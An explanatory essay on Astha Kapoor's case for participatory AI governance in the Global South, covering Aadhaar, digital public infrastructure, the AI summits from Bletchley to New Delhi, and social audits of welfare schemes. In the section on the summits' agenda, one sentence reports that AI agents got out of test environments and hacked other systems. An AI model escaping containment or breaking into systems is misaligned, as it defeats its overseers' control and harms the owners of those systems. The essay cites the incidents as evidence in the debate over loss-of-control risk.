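# Astha Kapoor on participatory AI governance from the Global South

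## Astha Kapoor's work and the debate it belongs to

Astha Kapoor is an Indian researcher and policy adviser who argues that the people whom artificial intelligence affects should hold decision-making power over it, and over the data that companies and governments use to build it. In her view it is not enough to give them access to the technology or to ask for their opinions. She is concerned above all with the Global South, a loose name for the countries of Africa, Latin America and much of Asia, and she works from Bangalore, where she co-founded the Aapti Institute, a research organisation. (She is not Sayash Kapoor, who also writes on AI policy.)

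She made the argument briefly in Deccan Herald's *AI summit democratisation must mean power not just access*, an opinion piece she wrote with Tim Davies of the campaign group Connected By Data shortly before India hosted an international AI summit in February 2026. The organisers had put "democratising" AI on the agenda, and Kapoor and Davies feared that this would come to mean more users, applications and markets. "Participation without power is performance," they wrote. As they use the word, a citizen can contest a product, bargain over it and help decide what it is for, whereas a consumer can only take it or leave it. By that standard, a ministry that puts a chatbot in every village has widened access, but it has not democratised AI until the villagers can get the chatbot changed or withdrawn.

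### Aadhaar and the Planning Commission

Early in her career, Kapoor worked on the use of technology for welfare. MyData's *Astha Kapoor*, a 2020 conference biography, lists research for Future State and for the Self-Employed Women's Association (SEWA), an Indian union of women in informal work; consulting at MicroSave and Dalberg, two firms that advise on development; advisory work for the philanthropy of the software billionaire Azim Premji; and a government job at the Planning Commission, which then drew up India's five-year plans. In interviews, she describes encountering Aadhaar at the Planning Commission. That seems a more likely source of her later ideas than her work for SEWA, which organises its members partly through cooperatives.

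Aadhaar, India's digital identity system, gives each resident a number linked to their fingerprints and iris scans. Kapoor was 23 or 24 when the pilots began in 2011. In *The Vaporstate* (2026), a Computer Says Maybe podcast series on governments' digital projects, she recalled officials demonstrating the system, whose records would hold little more than a name, a gender and an age. When someone asked how anyone could misuse that information, the officials replied that it could only help a person who wanted to target all women. She also recalled women telling her they liked Aadhaar because names change at marriage and papers go missing, but nobody could take this identity away from them. The government wanted to reduce what Indian officials call leakage, the loss of food, fuel and fertiliser subsidies on their way to the villages. Linking the government directly to each beneficiary was meant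 to cut out the middlemen.

Aadhaar began as proof of residence, but its uses grew to include checking subsidy rolls, then verifying customers for banks and phone companies, and then filing taxes. India had enrolled people for years before Parliament passed a law for the system in 2016. Kapoor avoided enrolling until 2022 by using her passport, driving licence and tax card. Then she lost the tax card and found she could not renew it without an Aadhaar number.

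A poor family has no such stock of spare documents, and if the scanner rejects a fingerprint, the family may go without its food ration. Mila Samdub, a writer on digital infrastructure who appeared with Kapoor on Computer Says Maybe, cited a randomised trial in which something like 2 million people in one state lost their rations for a couple of months during the rollout. He gave the figure loosely, and those people did get their rations back. But India's food programme has about 800 million people enrolled, so even a small failure rate affects millions. Kapoor's own example shows a different problem, which is that identifying people isn't enough to get food to them. When migrant workers left Bombay for their villages during the pandemic, their identity worked anywhere, but their rations were not supplied where they went, and for a time India had to open the programme to everyone.

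Others shared Kapoor's worries about Aadhaar. *A Deliberative Policy Ecology Approach* (2026), a journal article, traces civil society objections over surveillance, exclusion and poor connectivity to the project's early years. Aadhaar supports her argument that people can have access to a system without power over it, since more than a billion people enrolled but had very little say over its purposes. It is weaker evidence for participation as the remedy, because nobody knows whether giving people a say would have prevented the failures.

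### Digital public infrastructure

Aadhaar has since become the model for digital public infrastructure (DPI), the usual name for state-promoted shared digital systems for identity, payments and data exchange. Government agencies and companies build their own services on these systems. Kapoor briefly defines DPI as "reusable tech at scale". It is attractive because every bank and ministry needs to check who people are, and a country can build that check once. India promoted DPI during its 2023 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. According to Phenomenal World's *The State and Software Capital* (2025), dozens of governments are now embracing it as an alternative to American, Chinese and European technology.

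Her doubts about the word "public" are clearest in the case of the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), India's instant system for moving money between bank accounts. Kapoor calls it swift and easy. UPI is an open protocol, so different companies can build payment apps on it. But the apps cannot take a cut of each transfer, and according to Samdub, this favoured companies rich enough to run a payment service without earning anything from it. Despite the protocol's openness, Kapoor estimates that 85 to 90 per cent of payments now pass through two foreign-owned apps, Google's and Walmart's, while hardly anyone uses the public alternative. Her answer, in Data2X's *Reclaiming Power in the Digital Age* (2026), is "micro-sovereignty", her term for control of digital infrastructure by a community instead of a state or a company.

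### The Aapti Institute

Kapoor co-founded Aapti in 2019 with Sarayu Natarajan, whom the Centre for Responsible AI's *Sarayu Natarajan* lists as its founder. According to Data2X, they set it up to examine how technology changes people's relationships with work, government and themselves. In practice, Aapti has studied how people negotiate with digital systems, including by resisting them and working around them. In *Data could be more equal*, a 2022 Mozilla Foundation interview, Kapoor said the starting point was that governments assume digitising a service makes it easier to reach, when it often makes it harder. One of her examples came from Bangalore, where some neighbourhoods do not appear on Google Maps, so customers cannot find the small businesses there and residents get none of the benefits of being mapped.

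That interview dates from a period, from about 2020 to 2022, when her main subject was community data. This is information, such as maps or air-quality readings, that identifies no individual but can still affect a whole district, and she wanted trusted intermediaries to manage it on the community's behalf. She then turned to data cooperatives and DPI. By 2024, according to ADB's *Astha Kapoor*, she was working on "collaborative AI" built through cooperatives, leading a two-year study of women's digital trust in India, and co-chairing a task force on digital government services for the think-tank group that advises the G20. AI governance itself has since become her main subject, and in February 2025 she was in Paris for that year's AI summit.

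Older profiles still in circulation list posts Kapoor no longer holds. Tech Policy Press' *Astha Kapoor*, the fullest recent profile, dates her membership of a World Economic Forum council on data equity to 2023–24 and lists one current outside post, a seat on the board of the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data. The partnership also lists her as a board member, alongside senior figures from the United Nations, the World Bank and Microsoft. She argues against concentrated power while having regular access to the institutions that hold it.

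### AI governance and the four summits

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, international agreements and company policies that determine who may build AI systems, what data they may use, where others may use the systems, and who is responsible for the harm they cause. Much of it is national. Under India's guidelines, for instance, regulators should avoid "compliance-heavy regimes" and prefer technical safeguards. There is less international governance, and its most visible events since 2023 have been four summits.

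| Summit | Date | Main outcome | Who backed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, UK | November 2023 | Declaration on the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul, South Korea | May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | AI companies |
| Paris, France | February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union |
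| New Delhi, India | February 2026 | Declaration on AI Impact | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |

The UK government (2023) presented the Bletchley text as a shared understanding of opportunities and risks, and every later summit has produced a similar document rather than a treaty. Governments face no penalty for ignoring what they endorsed, and the companies' promises at Seoul were also voluntary. The New Delhi text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), contains the word "voluntary" ten times, and its passage on democratising AI is about affordability and access, the narrow reading that Kapoor and Davies had warned against.

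Even so, agreement at this level is hard to get. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris statement, although it was not binding (Business Standard, 2025). A year later, both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did China. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as bringing large investments but few binding commitments. A text with obligations would probably not have drawn the same signatures.

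*What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports that attendance at the summits grew from 100 people at Bletchley to over 1,000 in Paris and a recorded 600,000 in New Delhi, the first summit open to more than invited guests. Over the same period, the summits' focus moved from safety to innovation and national ambition. Kapoor has had a peripheral role, as a critic of the summits and as co-chair of a research symposium on participation held alongside the New Delhi summit. The next summit is due in Geneva in 2027.

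### What "Global South" hides

India was the first Global South country to host a summit in the series, and its officials promised to give that group a voice. Kapoor uses the term "Global South" but distrusts it. She wrote the opening essay of the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact*, a series of essays and interviews timed for the summit, with Sumedha Deshmukh, Amba Kak and Samdub. In it, they object that the term treats very different countries as a single bloc and implies that all of them are technologically backward.

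The countries of the Global South compete with one another. India advertises its data and its many uses for AI, Rwanda and Nigeria offer themselves as places to scale up a product, and the United Arab Emirates has capital to invest. India also sells software platforms to other countries of the South, so the division between those who supply technology and those who depend on it does not match the division between North and South. There are divisions within each country too. In India, Kapoor could do without an Aadhaar number for a decade, while people who lived on rations could not. If the Global South gains a seat at a summit, an Indian minister will probably fill it, but that would be little evidence that a villager with a ration card had any influence.

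"Global South" is still a fair shorthand for an imbalance in the AI industry, as long as nobody assumes that the countries it covers share a single interest. Many of the workers who label data and moderate content for AI companies live in these countries, and many of the minerals in the hardware come from them, but most of the leading companies are based elsewhere, above all in the United States.

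### The published record

Kapoor has presented her ideas mostly in short essays, newspaper columns, interviews and podcasts, and she wrote much of this work with others. The Deccan Herald piece has two authors, the *Reframing Impact* essay has four, and a policy brief on data cooperatives listed under her name in the Global Solutions Initiative's *Astha Kapoor* has fifteen. Readers can seldom tell which sentences in these texts are hers. The *Reframing Impact* series, which Aapti produced with the AI Now Institute and the media organisation The Maybe, also includes the views of twelve other people, which Kapoor does not necessarily share. AI Now Institute's *Introducing the Series* credits, among others, Audrey Tang on democratisation, Meredith Whittaker on open source and Naomi Klein on climate.

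There are few formal studies. Mozilla Foundation's *Astha Kapoor* lists one, a June 2024 report on data in Indian schools that followed a nine-month investigation by Mozilla and Aapti. Another is the research on women's trust, whose main finding is that women gain confidence with technology when they learn in supportive groups. This bears only indirectly on Kapoor's argument about who should govern a system, because it concerns how people come to use one.

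Numbers in the spoken sources also need care. In the podcast transcript, Kapoor says UPI handles a trillion transactions a day, which would be more than a hundred for every person on Earth. She may have misspoken, or the transcription software may have made an error, but her point about who owns the apps does not depend on the figure. A record of this kind is good evidence of what she thinks and why, but much weaker evidence that she is right. Judging that requires research on what happened when governments, companies and communities tried what she recommends, and other people have done most of it.

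Kapoor's work on AI addresses three disputes. The first is whether governments and companies meeting at summits can choose the right problems for AI governance, or whether the people who live with the systems must help choose them. The second is how much authority the public must hold before its involvement amounts to more than consultation. The third is whether communities can in practice control the data others take from them to build AI, or whether that control will stay with states and large companies.

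## Who sets the agenda for AI governance

Kapoor criticises the summits most fully in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, the *Reframing Impact* essay she published with Deshmukh, Kak and Samdub in January 2026, a month before the New Delhi meeting. They begin by saying that the hosts have usually admitted people by invitation and kept the second day for governments and companies, with hardly anyone from civil society present. Chief executives who ignore other international forums attend the summits, and the press comes with them.

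Deshmukh and colleagues object that governments make voluntary rules look respectable by celebrating the Bletchley declaration and the companies' safety promises at Seoul, while the companies carry on as before. The four also object that the formal commitments deal with what the most advanced systems might do in future and contain far less on jobs, competition or children's safety online, where people are already being hurt.

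The first objection would be stronger if the essay gave an example of a government that dropped a law because companies had promised to behave. Voluntary promises may also lead to laws. Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, told Fortune he hoped the companies' promises at New Delhi would begin a process leading to binding agreements.

The four considered whether campaigners should attend the summits at all, since campaigns against AI companies are most effective nationally, or locally for data centres. They saw one reason to take part. Hosts cannot fully control the debate they start, and Britain's emphasis on future catastrophe provoked a dispute about present harms. This lack of control can also work against campaigners. France chose public-interest AI as a theme, but the news coverage was mostly about President Macron promoting French companies.

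### Southern governments and the "third way"

Much of the essay is equally critical of governments in the South. Many fear that their countries will fall further behind without AI, and hope it will solve old problems such as poverty. So they offer their populations to foreign companies as customers and as a source of data. The companies gain a market and can present themselves as helping the poor. It is seldom clear who loses out, although data centres already take land, power and water from places that are short of them.

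In India, OpenAI was offering AI to teachers, Anthropic was promoting its models for farming and schools, and Google was using the country to test and improve its own models. Indian start-ups build on such models, and the essay questions whether the start-ups will be more than "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech companies". It also suggests watching whether talk of linguistic diversity at the summit would lead to support for local models, or just to foreign models that work in more languages.

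A farmer who wants advice in Marathi may not care who owns the model, and Deshmukh and colleagues do not show that a local model would serve him better. Kak conceded on the podcast Computer Says Maybe in February 2026 that people would probably lose something by moving from very large AI systems to smaller ones. The essay's criticism is about who ends up in control, not whether the product works.

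India calls its approach, in which technology is meant to serve the public, a "third way" distinct from the American and Chinese models. Its main example is digital public infrastructure (DPI). Deshmukh and colleagues think DPI's promoters wrongly assume that the system is guaranteed to benefit the public because any developer can connect software to it. They point to the payments system UPI, which Google Pay and PhonePe dominate, and to welfare, where automated decisions have cut people off from benefits with little accountability. They expect similar trouble with "open" AI, because a company can release a model under a loose definition of openness and still keep everyone dependent on its infrastructure.

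UPI shows that an open standard cannot prevent two companies from taking most of a market. It is less clear that the public lost control, because the ban on taking a cut of transfers still binds both companies' apps. But ministers and officials hold that control, and people who use UPI have no direct part in it.

### What Kapoor learned from DPI

On Computer Says Maybe, Kapoor attributed some of the success of digital public infrastructure (DPI) to the vagueness of the term. India used its G20 presidency to present many systems as a single achievement, which drew attention away from UPI fraud and from deaths that people have linked to Aadhaar. She went through the name word by word. "Digital" may mean that private companies take over the last stage of a public service, and "public" may mean only that the software is open. "Infrastructure" should entitle people to make demands about the system,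 as they might about a road or a water supply, but it may just mean that the system is very large.

Kapoor also described how hard it is to argue with a promise of development. Officials tell people who have no medical system that they will get one, and all they need is an ID. Later they need a payment app, and then a chatbot. Each request is small, and anyone who questions it seems to oppose growth or the nation. Kak was more hopeful, because public anger in the United States has already forced AI companies to take objections to data centres seriously. Kapoor did not expect similar resistance in India within 12 to 18 months unless somebody organised it. Ordinary people there have less room to bargain, she said, and their experience takes longer to affect politics.

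She had been much more hopeful about DPI in April 2023, during India's G20 presidency, when she and Keyzom Ngodup Massally of the United Nations Development Programme wrote *How Digital Public Infrastructure can serve as a building block* (2023) for the World Economic Forum. It discusses "data free flow with trust", a Japanese-backed plan for moving data across borders under agreed rules. India and several other Southern countries had stayed out, fearing "economic expropriation". Kapoor and Massally proposed that such countries first build DPI at home, so that they would have working data exchanges, privacy rules and better data, and could join on an equal footing. They called DPI "bottom-up, people-first infrastructure" and expected it to help close the digital divide.

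Even then, they made it a condition that DPI be inclusive and based on rights, and they noted that many countries had yet to write privacy standards. By 2026, Kapoor and her new co-authors were calling the record of DPI a set of cautionary tales. Her aims seem to have stayed much the same, while her trust in the governments and companies building these systems has fallen. Some of the difference may be due to whom she was writing with and for, since one article had a UN official as co-author and the other came from a project set up to challenge official language.

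### Her tests for a summit

Just after the Paris summit in February 2025, Kapoor joined Kak, the AI researcher Abeba Birhane and Mozilla's Nabiha Syed for a live discussion, released as Computer Says Maybe's *Paris Post-Mortem* (2025). Schoemaker (2025), in *Where Are All The People?*, reported a general view that the summit had done too little about either people or risk. The panel also discussed how AI's harms rarely lead to street protests because it is difficult to trace an injury back to the technology. Schoemaker did not record who said what. A year later, Kapoor recalled that she had left Paris wondering what the summits were for, and said she was still wondering.

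By then she was a little less critical of India than at the start of the year, which she said was because the organisers had given civil society groups space on the summit's first three days. She also saw symbolic value in a Southern country hosting the largest summit so far, with more than 100 countries involved and over 500 events beforehand. Kak expected only a "pageant between heads of state and tech CEOs".

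Kapoor wanted people to look past the symbolism and ask whether delegates from poorer countries could get visas, how much room African and Southeast Asian countries had, and whether civil society organisations could take part or large technology companies and philanthropies took all the places.

### Wider agenda or diluted agenda

India's organisers had a good case for changing the agenda. A few governments had chosen the one at Bletchley, and most developing countries worry more about access to AI than about catastrophe. In New Delhi, these countries could discuss skills, energy, science and the cost of computing. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* criticises the results but credits the summit with treating AI as a route to development as well as a source of risk.

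Through its working group on access, India also offered a charter on spreading AI resources and a platform called MAITRI, intended to save each country from starting from scratch. In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, Saurabh Garg traced both to the principles behind Aadhaar and UPI. That link would worry Kapoor, but it may appeal to a small country that cannot afford to develop its own systems, and that country's government has some right to decide.

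People who work on severe risks worried instead that the summits had become too broad. According to Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* (2026), the small meetings at Bletchley and Seoul produced concrete commitments because they had one subject, whereas New Delhi had seven. Nicolas Miailhe of AI Safety Connect, a group that brings governments together on the issue, feared that the new breadth would dilute what Bletchley had started. Lucia Velasco of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative asked what incentive an AI superpower has to discuss national security with a country that builds no advanced AI. She and her co-authors have proposed two tracks, one for leading countries and companies to deal with the safety of advanced models and another for a broader group to deal with public benefit.

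Abhishek Singh, one of the summit's lead organisers, told Transformer that frontier safety was still under discussion, but that "over the last two years, the worst has not come true." Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, as Reuters reported in December 2026. Neither company disclosed a catastrophe, but these incidents make it harder to describe loss of control as a speculative worry that only rich countries have time for.

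Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India rejects the claim that the New Delhi summit left safety and frontier risks behind. Brazil and Japan chaired its working group on safe and trusted AI, which was due to deliver a shared collection of testing tools and a "global governance framework for AI". The summit declaration included the collection and a voluntary guidance note, but not the framework. Afterwards, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, complained to Fortune that the official outcome omitted many dangers people had discussed in the corridors, including child safety and loss of control. So the wider agenda did little for child safety, one of the present harms that Kapoor and her co-authors had complained about, and the contest between present and future harms may matter less than their essay implies.

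Velasco is right that few countries can build these models, but an agent that breaks into computer networks could do so in countries that had no part in making it. Her smaller track would exclude those countries from discussions of a danger they share. It would also depend on the kind of promise made at Seoul, which Deshmukh and colleagues consider nearly worthless. But including a country in the discussions would not give it the expertise to test a model or the power to make an American company withdraw it.

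Some researchers in the South want to build that expertise. Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, told Transformer that mainstream safety work had not adequately included Southern expertise or realities. She and partners including the Digital Futures Lab and ITS Rio planned to launch a Global South Research Network on AI Safety at the summit. Research ICT Africa wants a safety agenda that starts with hate campaigns, discrimination and damage to elections, and that holds developers responsible from design until after release. Such an agenda is a better answer to Bletchley's than asking governments to drop safety in favour of access, and it fits Kapoor's view that the people who live with a system should help define its problems.

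### What happened in New Delhi

Kapoor had expected 40,000 people at India's AI summit. NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026) put registrations above 250,000. The official attendance figure, repeated in NeGD's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, is much higher but may count people once for each day they attended. Attendance is also a poor measure of influence. According to Deccan Herald's *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public*, organisers brought in students to swell the numbers and added women to panels at the last minute.

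According to IndiaAI's *Visa information*, ordinary passport holders from eligible countries could apply for electronic conference visas for the summit, while others had to go through an Indian embassy or consulate. NBC News mentioned complaints about visas, but without figures on refusals by nationality, there is no way to tell whom the system kept out. Alanoca and Okolo pointed out that the dates were also a problem, because the summit overlapped with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan.

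African governments attended the summit, and India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, spoke of significant African representation at the closing briefing, according to Digital Watch's summary, *Press Briefing by HMIT Ashwani Vaishnav on AI Impact Summit 2026*. *India AI Impact Summit*, by the African digital policy organisation CIPESA, describes African campaigners, academics and business leaders as largely sidelined. Both accounts can be true, because a minister's presence meets one of Kapoor's tests but does not show whether the others are met.

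The New Delhi Declaration had been signed by 88 countries and organisations on 21 February and by 91 three days later, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). India's Ministry of External Affairs has since listed one more. Research ICT Africa put the split at 75 per cent Global South and 35 per cent Global North, which adds up to 110 per cent. About 47 of the 90 countries on the ministry's list are in the Global South, depending on how one classifies countries such as Singapore and the Gulf states. Twelve signatories are African, including Kenya, Ethiopia and Rwanda but not Nigeria or South Africa. Five are Southeast Asian, but Vietnam, Thailand and Malaysia are missing. The list is broad, but it does not show who wrote the declaration.

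Civil society had more access to the AI Impact Summit than to earlier summits, but not to all of it. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, credit India with putting civil society sessions on the main programme, and their own side event drew more than 400 people. But on the fourth day, when the Prime Minister spoke and heads of state and senior executives were present, the organisers did not let civil society attend. Amnesty International's claim in *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices* (2026) that strong civil society engagement was "woefully absent from the start" therefore fits the fourth day well enough, but is too sweeping for the first three.

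The programme also favoured governments and companies. Government bodies helped organise about 40 per cent of the sessions, and companies and industry associations another 35 per cent, according to Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Impact Summit promises little more than spectacle*. Chief executives had their own round table, but unions and human rights groups had no comparable meeting. Tech Policy Press' *India's AI summit could prove to be New Delhi's lost opportunity* reports that the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, examined the events and found that the theme of democratisation had not brought more room to discuss privacy, discrimination or the sharing of value. Most of these critics are campaigners who want more space for people like themselves, but the session counts and the closed day do not depend on their opinions.

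The results bore out much of what Kapoor and her co-authors had predicted. According to Fortune, leading AI companies made two voluntary promises. One was to improve the testing of their models in under-represented languages and cultures, so that the models would work better outside English-speaking markets. Kapoor and her co-authors had warned of this outcome in their essay, with dominant models gaining wider reach and no promise of support for local ones. The other promise was to publish anonymised summaries of how people use AI. Singh had wanted companies to share usage data with governments, so the host got a version of its request onto the agenda.

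Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, spoke openly about the US delegation's aims, rejecting centralised oversight of AI and urging countries to build their "sovereign" capability on American technology. Deshmukh and colleagues had called that sort of offer "sovereignty-as-a-service". Their picture of India courting foreign capital was incomplete, though, because the largest pledges came from two Indian conglomerates, Reliance with $110 billion over seven years and Adani with $100 billion by 2035. If that money arrives, it will strengthen Indian companies relative to American ones, but it will not give Indian citizens any more say over either.

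### The road to Geneva

Hickok and colleagues attribute civil society's weak position to how governments organise the summits. The summits have no permanent secretariat, nobody checks whether the previous year's promises were kept, and there is no set procedure for getting outside proposals into the final text. Each host decides whom to admit and when. Campaigners receive more invitations to speak than they used to but still have almost no part in choosing the topics. In April 2026, Hickok and colleagues wrote that they wanted governments, companies and civil society to deliberate together, both at the 2027 Geneva summit and at the then-upcoming UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A UN process could provide some of the continuity the summits lack, but it would need the companies to take part, and their chief executives have so far preferred the summits.

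Geneva may be harder to reach than New Delhi was. Alanoca and Okolo point to Swiss visas and Geneva's prices, which are among the world's highest. They ask for financial support for those who need it and for civil society to help design the agenda. They are wary of the UN telecommunications agency's AI for Good summit, already held in the city, where almost half the speakers in 2025 came from technology companies and organisers censored Birhane's remarks on AI's effects on society. In April, groups planning ahead also did not know who would be in charge. Switzerland was confirmed as host only in New Delhi, and nobody had yet confirmed the United Arab Emirates' announcement that it would co-host in 2027 and take over in 2028.

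## What public participation in AI must include

Campaigners given a place at a summit can speak, but nobody has to act on what they say. In their Deccan Herald article, Kapoor and Davies made a similar complaint about public participation in AI. They wrote that so far it has mostly meant short consultations, limited surveys and pilot projects with little influence. They also wrote that companies that do consult the public often do so only in their home country, although people everywhere use their products. The article names no company, so this last claim is hard to check.

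Kapoor and Davies define democracy as people's power to decide how a society distributes resources, power and value. By that definition, neither top-down regulation nor government investment makes AI democratic, and wider access mainly creates more consumers.

### The case for access

Saurabh Garg, who once ran the Aadhaar authority, chaired the summit's working group on democratising AI resources. In Singh and Garg's *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?* (2026), an interview for Carnegie India, he said that the main worry among the 30 or more countries taking part was "the uneven concentration of critical AI resources", meaning computing power, good datasets and advanced models. Many poorer countries feared missing out on AI's benefits.

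India has responded at home by sharing the expensive parts of AI. Garg said the government had made nearly 40,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI, available to researchers and start-ups in under two years. He wants countries to pool datasets, tools and expertise in a similar way through MAITRI, the summit's sharing platform.

This is a good argument, because a team building a speech tool for a smaller Indian language needs recordings and chips before anyone can argue about who should govern the tool, and a right to decide about systems that nobody can afford to build is of little use. But Garg's plan would give resources to governments, researchers and companies, and villagers affected by their software would have no more say than before. He called the group's work "inclusive and bottom-up", and it did consult civil society, though most of the bargaining he described was between countries. BehanBox's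 *We need to remove the halo around AI* (2026) criticises the working groups for giving priority to experts. The group also did not settle who would pay for the sharing platform or what rules would apply when data crosses borders.

### Three proposals in one sentence

Kapoor and Davies want frontline workers to gauge public opinion, social audits to produce evidence and accountability, and communities to evaluate AI repeatedly in their own languages. They propose all this in one sentence and do not say how any of it would work. By their own standard, two of the proposals fall short, because gauging opinion is a kind of consultation and a ministry can ignore an evaluation. Only social audits already have a law that obliges officials to answer.

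Frontline workers, such as the health workers who visit homes, could reach people who would never fill in an online survey. But people may not speak freely to someone who can affect their benefits. In *Social Audits and MGNREGA Delivery*, a study of India's rural jobs scheme, Afridi and Iversen (2014) found that the officers in charge of audit hearings blamed most of the problems with wages on the field assistant, a frontline contract worker who usually lived in the village. Villagers are unlikely to have told him what they thought of the scheme.

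### How a social audit works

Social audits began in Rajasthan in the 1990s, when labourers on public works asked why they were not getting the minimum wage. Officials told them that the records showed they had done too little work, and that the records were secret. Nikhil Dey helped found the Mazdoor Kisan Shakti Sangathan (MKSS), the workers' and peasants' organisation that fought to make the records public. He told the AI Now Institute that when campaigners read the records aloud at public hearings, they found dead people listed as workers and buildings that did not exist. The campaign led to India's Right to Information Act and contributed to a 2005 law, MGNREGA, that guaranteed rural households 100 days of paid manual work a year and made social audits compulsory.

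Andhra Pradesh, in the south, developed the best-known version. As Afridi and Iversen describe it, state and district auditors first demand the attendance and payment records from the local office. They recruit people who have worked on the scheme and train them for two days. For about a week, the team goes from village to village, asking the labourers named in the records whether they worked the days and received the money listed, and inspecting the roads and ponds the scheme paid for. The responsible officials must then attend a public hearing, where the auditors read out the complaints, witnesses confirm or dispute them, and the accused can defend themselves. The officer in charge decides who was responsible for each confirmed irregularity and passes the findings on for action.

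Social audits don't work without the records. Sowmya Kidambi, a former MKSS member who ran the audits in Andhra Pradesh and later Telangana, says in BehanBox's *Inside The Radical Promise Of Social Audits Under MGNREGA* that officials hid files, claimed to have lost them, or kept the auditors waiting. This largely stopped when the state threatened to suspend anyone who failed to produce records within 48 hours. She also recalls a minister's brother abducting an auditor to stop an audit, and releasing him only after she threatened to go to the police.

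### An illustration: auditing pension software

Kapoor and Davies give no design for a social audit of AI, so the example here is invented, but it is based on a real problem. Dey said that two million people in Rajasthan had just lost their pensions because they could not prove to a biometric system that they were alive.

Suppose a state uses software to find pensioners who have died or moved away and stop their payments. In a village with 400 pensioners, it has stopped payments to 30.

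The auditors would need the 30 names, the date and reason for each stop, the data the software used, and the rule or score that triggered the decision. They would also need to know whether an official approved each decision and whether anyone warned the pensioner. They would need the supplier's contract too, which should specify who can change the software.

They then visit all 30 homes. Five of the pensioners have died, three have moved and 22 still live there, so payments were wrongly stopped in 73 per cent of cases. The team also visits some of the 370 people who are still being paid, in case the software has missed deaths. If 16 of the 22 are labourers with worn fingerprints, the auditors have a likely cause, but they would need to combine results from many villages to be confident of it.

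The 22 pensioners can prove they are alive by attending the hearing, where the pensions officer and the supplier have to explain what happened. The remedy would include restoring the 22 pensions with arrears and requiring a home visit before the software can stop anyone else's pension. A local officer could probably get the pensions restored, but only the state government could order the home visits. An audit that binds only local staff would leave the software making the same mistakes, which would then have to be corrected village by village.

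In *Social Audits of AI*, Kumar and Khullar (2025) of Georgia Tech proposed a 2026 pilot with Noora Health, a health non-profit. Their process has five steps, from gathering information to resolving complaints, and they would also test the algorithm and analyze its usage logs. They intended to publish the findings at conferences in 2027.

### What happened in Andhra Pradesh

The best evidence on whether social audits work still comes from audits of roads and wages. Afridi and Iversen collected official audit reports for 300 village councils, three in each of 100 randomly chosen sub-districts, covering up to three rounds of audits between 2006 and 2010. Because the state had not chosen at random which places to audit first, they compared later audits with the first one in the same sub-district and allowed for trends over time in each district.

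Repeated audits did not significantly reduce the number of complaints about wages and work, though there was weak evidence that each one involved less money. Complaints about materials, such as bribes, missing receipts and projects that did not exist, were about three times as common in the second audit as in the first, and four times as common in the third. These also involved larger sums. Afridi and Iversen argue that dishonest officials adapted by stealing more through materials because villagers found that harder to detect.

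Better auditing could also produce more complaints. Afridi and Iversen tried to rule this out, partly by checking complaints from the audit teams separately, but they had no independent measure of theft and no group of villages without audits. Officials might have stolen even more if nobody had been checking. The study does show fairly clearly that little happened after the audits. By 2013, the officers presiding over hearings in the eight districts studied had held somebody responsible for 107,387 irregularities. Fewer than 1 per cent led to dismissal or criminal action, and the state had yet to recover 87 per cent of the missing money.

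Kidambi says that audits in Andhra Pradesh and several other states were "a strong deterrent". In 2022, she says, more than 20 central government teams inspected Telangana at short notice and found few problems, all of which her auditors had already flagged. That was over a decade after the period in the study, and things may have improved by then. These findings are better evidence that the auditors were finding problems than that they were preventing them, and Kidambi calls weak follow-up perhaps the most critical weakness.

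Two randomised trials that Afridi and Iversen discuss suggest, but do not prove, that follow-up matters. In Uganda, villagers met the staff of their health centres and agreed a written plan of who would do what by when, and deaths among young children fell sharply. In the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, meetings about the quality of village schools ended without such a plan and had no measurable effect. The results may also differ because parents can recognise a bad clinic more easily than bad teaching.

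The same difficulty would arise with AI. A pensioner knows that her money has stopped, just as a labourer knows he has not been paid, but she cannot tell whether the software treats her caste worse than others or whether the supplier overcharged for it. In the first round in Andhra Pradesh, residents made 80 per cent of the complaints about labour, but the audit teams made 80 per cent of those about materials. Residents got better at spotting complicated fraud but still needed the professionals. A social audit of AI would need technical staff as well as villagers.

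Cost is a weaker objection than it might seem, since the Andhra Pradesh audits took only 0.5 to 1 per cent of the scheme's spending, though technical staff would add to that. Devesh Kapur, a political scientist who commented on the study, had a more basic objection. He argued that Taiwan and South Korea ran effective poverty programmes without social audits because their public administration worked. He saw the audits as a way round a dysfunctional state, and was unsure whether they would help repair it or leave it as it was. A competent regulator that tested pension software before its release would spare people many hearings. But India has told its regulators to regulate AI lightly, and someone would still have to check whether they were doing their job.

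### The new employment law

When Kapoor and Davies praised social audits under India's "Right to Work", Parliament had already voted to replace MGNREGA, the law that required them. MGNREGA lapsed on 1 July 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau's notice *Viksit Bharat* (2026). Its replacement raises the guarantee to 125 days of work and keeps social audits compulsory. The preamble to the new Act, the Government of India's *Viksit Bharat—Guarantee for Rozgar And Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)* (2025), also provides for using AI in planning, audits and reducing the risk of fraud, so villagers may soon be auditing a scheme that uses AI to look for fraud among them.

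The Ministry of Rural Development's draft *Audit of Scheme Rules 2026* (2026), published for comment in August, addresses some of the failings in Andhra Pradesh. It would require an audit in every village council area at least once every six months, and auditors would receive the records 15 days in advance. Officials would have 30 days to report what they had done about the findings. States would have five months to recover stolen money and seven to finish the process.

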